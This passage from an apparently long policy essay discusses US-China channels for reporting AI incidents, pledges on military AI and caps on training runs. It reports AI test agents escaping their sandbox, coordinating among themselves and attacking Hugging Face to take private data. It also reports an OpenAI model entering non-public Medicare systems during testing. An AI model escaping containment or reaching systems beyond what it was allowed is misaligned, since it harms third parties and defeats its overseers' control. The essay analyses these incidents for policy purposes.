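But the convention has no penalty for failing to report, and it makes reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied an accident there and notified nobody. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to report. Other countries still knew of the release because radiation can be detected from far away. An escaped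 AI agent may leave only a few odd entries in a server's log, so its home government could hide the accident more easily.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, shows how much an alert about an AI incident could depend on a company. Huxiu gives the fullest figures. Between 8 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Around 700 of them escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet, attacked Hugging Face's servers and obtained private data. OpenAI later published a 37-page report.

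OpenAI should first have warned Hugging Face and the US government, as soon as it knew where the agents had gone. Washington would have had reason to alert Beijing once OpenAI knew that agents were loose on the internet and that it could not account for all of them. Chinese developers also publish models on Hugging Face, and agents searching for data might have moved on to a Chinese laboratory. An American agent inside a Chinese laboratory's network would look a lot like American espionage.

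Washington could have sent a short first message within an hour or so of learning of the escape. The message could have stated that the agents came from a company's test and not a government operation, listed the internet addresses they were using, explained how to recognise the agents and named an engineer to call. It should have left out the software flaws that the agents exploited, at least until somebody had fixed them. Washington could then have sent daily updates until OpenAI had shut down every agent. If OpenAI had already stopped them all by the time it told Washington, a routine notice the next day would have been enough.

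Hugging Face's customers needed to know promptly whether the agents had taken their data. Everyone else needed an early public statement and, after the repairs, a full account of how the agents had escaped and co-ordinated. OpenAI's report provided much of that account, but a company has an interest in how it describes its own accident. An independent investigator with access to the logs could have checked the report.

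Xiao cites the case as evidence for international co-operation, since an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the agents. But Hugging Face's staff needed no help from the Chinese government to use the model, because its weights were already public. A channel between governments would have added a warning to potential victims in China.

The line might not have covered this case. Karson and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response." A theft of data from one American company might not meet that definition, even though 700 agents loose on the internet would alarm most governments. It would be safer to judge an accident by the harm it could still cause than by the damage so far.

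### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of an intelligence report written with the help of AI. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, relays the details. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo, then used AI to write up the result. The report wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a closer review exposed the error. The episode "almost started a war," according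 to CNN's sources.

The Pentagon declined to comment, according to Huxiu, and a Chinese spokesperson claimed to know nothing about it. Anonymous sources may exaggerate how close the boarding came to happening, and neither government has published an account.

Bessent proposed the incident channel two days after CNN's report, and Huxiu suggests, based on this timing, that the report led to the channel. The report may have added urgency, but officials had already planned the talks, and researchers had already proposed an alert line. Neither government has linked the report to the proposal.

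An AI incident line would probably not have prevented the mistake, because nobody in the American command knew about the AI error until the final review and so had nothing to report. Officials could have asked Beijing about the cargo over an ordinary diplomatic or military line, but if the intelligence had been correct, the question might have given the crew time to hide the evidence. Having a second analyst check the report earlier would have been a better safeguard.

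Once the operation was called off, the right message depended on what China had seen. If the crew or Chinese forces had noticed the aircraft, the United States should have told China's military within minutes that its forces were leaving and would not board. The two governments' planned memorandum on military crisis communication would be a suitable place for procedures for such messages. If China had noticed nothing, there was no emergency, and American officials could have waited some weeks. They could then have explained in a closed meeting that an AI-assisted report had misidentified a cargo, and described the new checks, without revealing the intercepts.

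Some American officials would object to disclosing such an embarrassing error, and the case for disclosure is weaker than in the Hugging Face example. But Beijing learned about it from CNN anyway, with no explanation of what the military had changed. The Pentagon should at least have promptly told the relevant congressional committees and published a short, unclassified account after its review. Other armed forces also use chatbots to analyse intelligence and could make the same error.

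### Weakness, deception and silence

An alert gives a rival useful information about the sender's weaknesses. If Arden reports that criminals have stolen a powerful model, Brell might look for a copy of its own. A report of an unpatched software flaw could be even more useful to Brell's hackers. American officials already worry about a 2021 Chinese rule that requires technology companies to report newly found flaws to the government within 48 hours.

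Keeping the alert narrow reduces this danger. Arden can tell Brell how to recognise and block a runaway agent without explaining how it escaped, or warn that a stolen model is helping attackers without revealing where the copies are. Even a narrow alert reveals some information, such as that Arden has a model capable of escaping. Arden should therefore send one only when Brell might otherwise suffer serious harm or retaliate by mistake, and report lesser failures through the technical exchange or the public record.

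A government could also use the line to lie. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader. Carter publicly called the reply false.

Even so, an alert from a state that sometimes lies can be informative. Suppose Brell finds an agent from Arden in its power grid and thinks there is a 40% chance that Arden sent it deliberately. Brell expects Arden to report 90% of genuine accidents, and to pass off 30% of deliberate attacks as accidents. If an alert arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

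(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 18%.

If Arden would lie about every attack, the figure would be 43%, and the alert would not reassure Brell at all. Brell should therefore check what it can in the message, such as whether the agent stops when Arden claims to have shut it down.

The same example reveals a less obvious danger. If no alert arrives, the chance of an attack rises to

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 82%.

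Once a line for reporting incidents exists, silence looks suspicious, but Arden's government may be silent because the company has not noticed or reported the escape. A right to ask questions would help, since Brell could describe what it had found before drawing a conclusion. Jiang's proposal would let the sender classify an event as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, so it could reply quickly without claiming to know more than it does. Honest mistakes should also be easy to correct, because a government that feared blame for a false alarm would wait until it was certain, and by then the alert might be useless.

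Another objection is that a private line could become an excuse for not telling the public. Officials who had informed Beijing might feel they had done their duty, and both governments might prefer to keep an embarrassing accident between themselves. The Soviet government did not begin evacuating Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl plant, until about 36 hours after the explosion. A private warning to Sweden would not have helped Pripyat's residents.

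One remedy is to set a deadline for publication whenever an alert is sent. Software researchers already do this. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Governments could adopt a similar period for the technical account of an AI incident, with an outside reviewer to approve any extension. People in immediate danger would be warned at once. Neither government should be able to veto what the other publishes about its own accidents, a power each side had over the proceedings of the Standing Consultative Commission.

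A publication deadline may discourage some alerts, because the sender knows that the accident will become public. Governments could reduce this effect by publishing the cause and the harm but keeping the messages confidential. American aviation offers a precedent for confidential reporting by companies and their staff. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation.

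Publication also matters to countries outside the channel. EconoTimes reported that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare health system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, which needed a direct warning and a published account that other health services could learn from.

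## Should limits on AI development and military use be agreed in public?

Unlike accident reporting, limits on development and military use would restrict what AI the United States and China can build and use. The two countries have not agreed on any limit on development. American officials have announced two joint pledges on military use, but the Chinese government has confirmed only one of them. Two armies could keep a rule about AI secret, but it would not reassure outsiders. A limit on development would be hard to carry out in secret.

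### The pledges in Lima and Shenzhen

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The same words appear in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published within a day by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Both governments also published a less specific sentence about developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

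Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). A reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text from Seoul that also ruled out AI in nuclear launches, but Sullivan would not explain what had changed. Officials had negotiated the Lima sentence privately before publishing it, which may have made it easier for China to accept. China may also have preferred a joint statement with the United States to a text that many countries had drafted.

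The Shenzhen pledge of November 2026 is much less clear. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described it in three ways, all of which AsiaOne quotes:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI);
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

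These are different rules. Some warships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without a sailor's order. A rule about "any" military decision might forbid this, while a rule about "major" operations would probably allow it. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that the two countries promised at Lima, because an officer who types in a list of targets is involved even if software decides when to fire.

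Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting confirms none of the three versions, and its account of the September talks in Washington does not mention military decisions either. Beijing published the Lima pledge promptly, so its silence after Shenzhen counts somewhat against Bessent's account. But a government can be slow to confirm a real agreement. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the United States was slow to confirm the AI dialogue in May.

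Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after Shenzhen, neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

### What a pledge adds when nobody can check it

No inspector could confirm that a country was keeping either pledge. Even if China let Americans examine its launch system, it could change the software hours later without their knowing. The Lima pledge also required little of either side. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. The pledge therefore gives a rival little reason to feel much safer.

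A public pledge may mainly affect the country that makes it. An engineer who receives a plan for an automated launch system can cite the president's published words when objecting. Legislators can ask whether the armed forces are complying, and a leaked plan would embarrass the government. Most of these people would not know about a secret pledge. Publicity matters more now that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has signed a strategy to move the armed forces towards an "AI-first" way of fighting, as China Central Television (2026) reported. An officer who has Hegseth's strategy on paper and knows the Shenzhen pledge only from a television interview will probably follow the strategy.

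A published text can also remain useful after a government that agreed to it leaves office. Sullivan admitted he had no assurance that Trump would keep the Lima pledge. But Chinese state television was still citing it in October 2026, and a future American negotiator could at least start from wording that Beijing had accepted.

A public pledge may reassure people more than it should. American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Humans were involved throughout, so the boarding would not have broken a rule that merely required human involvement. A better rule would require whoever gives the order to check the AI's conclusion against independent evidence first. Governments could publish that rule and explain their procedures to each other in confidence.

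Trump and Xi could clear up the confusion over Shenzhen by publishing one agreed sentence when they meet in Miami in mid-December. The wording might take some work, because Trump's order of 29 September requires the US government to call AI "super intelligence", a term China has not adopted.

### Why a secret limit on development would be hard to enforce

Companies build most frontier AI, so they would have to carry out any limit on its development. Anthropic has argued that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, which quotes this passage, calls the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control. The US government would probably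 need a new law to impose such a pause, and Congress could hardly pass one in secret.

Automated AI research is harder to limit than training runs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. A complete ban on AI that helps build AI would therefore stop much of their ordinary work. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei has since proposed a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would improve itself with little human help.

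Governments could set a speed limit on AI development, for example by capping the share of experiments that AI may run without human approval, or by requiring a developer to wait before using a new model for research. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period for each of its own new frontier models. Satellites and electricity meters would not show whether a company was obeying such a rule. The company's own researchers would be the best witnesses, but they could report a breach only if they knew about the rule, so keeping it secret would remove one of the main ways to enforce it.

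A threshold for dangerous capabilities would also have to be at least partly public. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) explains that Amodei's June essay proposed having independent testers examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could block or reverse the model's release if the testers found an unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. A company has to know the threshold to obey it, and a court would want to see it if the company objected, though the test questions could stay secret.

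In Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. But a rule about release would not cover a dangerous model that a developer trains and uses only internally, where thieves could copy it or it could speed up the company's own research.

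Third countries are another reason to publish a limit. Suppose the best models in Arden and Brell score 100 on some test of ability, while Corvia's best model scores 70 and gains 5 points a month. If Arden and Brell stop, Corvia will catch up in six months. They would want Corvia to stop too, but they cannot ask it to join a pause without revealing that the pause exists. If they say nothing, Corvia will keep racing against two countries that have already stopped. It may also notice that Arden and Brell no longer release better models, and conclude that they have moved their best work into secret military programmes.

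### Who would suggest a pause first?

The case for starting in private is that neither leader wants to offer a pause publicly. Opponents at home could call the offer a sign of weakness, and the leader would gain nothing from it if the rival refused. Trump has said the United States must have the most powerful AI systems, so a public offer would be particularly awkward for him.

Brell might also suspect a trap. A pause would keep Brell behind if Arden is ahead, and would give Arden time to catch up if it is behind, so Brell can find a reason to refuse either way. In 1986 the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When they said that the plan came from Ronald Reagan, 90% of people thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. Only 44% thought so when they said it came from Mikhail Gorbachev.

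Chinese officials might react similarly to an American proposal, but there is little public evidence of how they have judged one. Chinese scholars have expressed different views. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against rules defined by the United States alone, while a centre at the same university called AI risk a shared issue that may transcend the two countries' geopolitical interests.

In private, the two sides could write a proposal together, so that neither had to present it as its own. This could hide who suggested a pause, but it would not persuade a leader who didn't want one. Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky wrote a joint proposal on missiles in 1982, and both governments rejected it.

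On 23 September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules on AI. Amodei's example of a first step was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. This should be fairly easy to agree on, because most countries have already promised in a 1972 convention not to make such weapons. But the convention has no inspectors, and a new promise about AI would not change that.

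Altman called for countries to share incident reports quickly. He also said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. As Roytburg points out, this undercuts the industry's usual argument that companies are in a race they cannot escape.

Executives can raise an idea without committing their governments to it, and a president could later adopt it without having been the first to suggest it. By late July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had also called publicly for restraint by signing the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Public argument can persuade the voters and legislators who would have to support a law, which secret talks cannot do.

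The risk is that leaders will answer in public too, and each time they repeat a position, a later change of mind becomes harder to explain. Trump had rejected global control of AI the day before Altman and Amodei spoke, so they did not cause his position. But he expressed a similar view two days later, and in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The two executives also cannot speak for Chinese companies.

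### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

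Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, six weeks is 12% to 23% of the American lead over China. But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement in full.

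The delay is an ambiguous signal to China. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Both would help the company, so a sceptic in Beijing could dismiss the delay as ordinary engineering. Outsiders also cannot easily check what Anthropic's chips are doing during the delay.

Could one side's public restraint lead the other to hold back too? In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a state could reduce tension by announcing a small concession, carrying it out and inviting its rival to respond. The record since then is mixed:

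- In June 1963, Kennedy announced his halt to atmospheric nuclear tests, and the test ban followed within two months.
- In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests 18 months later.
- In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from the army and navy. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

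In 1963 and 1991, both sides already had reasons to stop. In 1985, the United States still wanted to test new weapons, so it turned down the offer. American and Chinese developers still want to train larger models, so the situation today looks more like the one in 1985.

Biological weapons may be a closer comparison because, like training runs, they are hard to observe. Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, which helped to produce the 1972 convention banning them. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it, but the Soviet Union then broke it by secretly expanding its programme.

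A short pause is at least a cheap way to find out whether a rival will respond. Suppose that lasting mutual restraint would be worth 10 points to Arden. If Brell does not respond, a six-week pause loses Arden 1 point and a six-month pause loses it 4. If *p* is the chance that Brell responds, a six-week pause is worthwhile for Arden when

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means that *p* must be above 9%. A six-month pause requires 10*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or a chance above 29%. The drawback is that Brell may be less likely to respond to a short pause, because it could mistake it for a routine delay.

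Anthropic could make its intention clearer by saying what it wants in return. It could, for example, offer to wait another six weeks if two named rivals delayed their next training runs and let outsiders verify the delay. OpenAI would be the obvious company to ask first, since it also wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz. American competitors would need protection from antitrust law before they agreed on a joint delay. As of 5 December, no Chinese developer was known to have announced a similar delay, though only five days had passed.

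### Chips for safety

The United States could also offer China something in return for a limit, such as looser export controls on AI chips. At the Geneva talks in 2024, China's delegation wanted relief from the controls, and Xi was still asking for it in September 2026.

The United States and China have already relaxed export controls on each other in public. By May 2026 the United States had eased some chip controls, including those on Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. But a safety commitment is much harder to check than a promise to export minerals, because an importer can count the shipments.

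Supporters of trading chips for limits can argue that China has little reason to accept a ceiling that would keep it behind unless it gets something in return. Chips could also help with enforcement, because the seller can deliver them gradually. Suppose Arden agrees to sell Brell 120,000 chips over a year, in batches of 10,000, each delivered after inspectors confirm another month of compliance. If they discover a breach after five batches, Arden can keep the other 70,000. Inspectors would also know more about chips Arden had sold openly than about chips Brell had smuggled.

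Opponents can answer that Brell would keep the 50,000 chips it had already received and could use them to train a forbidden model. Singer argues that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. He favours narrow talks on extreme risks, because managing those risks is in both countries' interest. If he is right, Washington would be making concessions to get precautions that China has its own reasons to take, and Beijing might learn to withhold them until it received another concession.

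This objection is stronger for basic precautions than for a ceiling on training. China would benefit from making sure its models do not help terrorists build biological weapons, even if the United States did nothing. It would gain much less from limiting its own training while the United States remained ahead.

The two governments could not long hide a deal that exchanged chips for limits on AI, because Nvidia reports its sales to investors and Congress watches exports to China closely. Once the terms were public, American critics would say that the president had given a rival chips in return for a promise. He could defend the deal more easily if each delivery followed a published finding that China had complied. Xi would look weak if he accepted a ceiling on Chinese AI in return for second-tier chips that few Chinese companies wanted. Bessent said that these companies had ordered few H200s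 while they tried to build their own chips, and that Trump would not let them buy anything more advanced.

American policy is moving the other way. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

### A temporary training cap, step by step

Suppose Arden and Brell want a six-month ban on training runs larger than 10²⁷ operations. They could combine private and public steps, and the attempt could fail at any step.

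In January, engineers from both countries meet at an unofficial workshop. They have no mandate to negotiate, so they discuss the technical question of what counts as one training run. They conclude that a cap must include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and that subsidiaries of one company must count as a single developer. Beijing might be comfortable with this start, since Quartz (2026) cites a source who said in July that China wanted technical engagement on AI rather than political talks. The workshop will achieve little if the leading companies don't send their experts, or if nobody in either government reads the results.

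In March, the two leaders authorise envoys to negotiate. They announce the talks but close the sessions. Arden proposes a cap of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, Brell proposes 5 × 10²⁶, and the envoys settle on 10²⁷. Each side consults a few legislators and company engineers in confidence. One of the companies might then rush to finish a huge training run before the cap begins. The negotiators can discourage this by counting all the computing a model has used since 1 January, so that a developer cannot continue training a model that is already over the cap. A greater danger is that one leader wants only to be seen talking and never approves a figure.

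In June, Arden and Brell publish the cap, its start and end dates, the definition of a training run, the penalties for companies and the notice either country must give before withdrawing. Defining a cap in computing operations would let the United States and China avoid arguing over the terms "artificial" and "super" intelligence. Both legislatures pass laws to bind their companies, and the two governments invite Corvia to join. Either legislature may instead reject the text or insist on an exemption for its own armed forces. Corvia may also refuse to join and keep training, and Arden and Brell could not then extend the cap for long without losing their lead.

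The governments keep one technical annex confidential. It lists the data centres, the number of chips at each and the places where inspectors will install sensors, which could help thieves or saboteurs. The annex may explain how inspectors measure training but must not change the cap or exempt anyone from it. If it secretly allowed Arden's army one larger run, the published text would mislead everyone who relied on it. A few legislators with security clearance should therefore read the annex before the vote. Spies might still steal it, and the governments would then have to move the sensors and strengthen security at the sites.

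Once the cap begins, inspectors publish a short statement each month. They need a verdict between "complied" and "breached" because their measurements will be inexact. If they can be wrong by 10% and measure a run at 1.05 × 10²⁷ operations, Arden may have broken the cap or the inspectors may have overestimated. They could give Arden 14 days to explain in private and then publish their conclusion. Governments may press the inspectors to overlook a breach, or a single company's mistake may become a public scandal that ends the agreement.

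The end of the six months is also risky because companies will have built more chips and prepared larger runs, and they may all start training at once. The governments should decide by the fourth month whether to renew the cap. If it expires unless both countries renew it, an opponent in either country can end it just by delaying renewal. If it continues until one country withdraws, a leader who wants to leave has to say so publicly. But the legislatures might have accepted the cap only because it would expire automatically.
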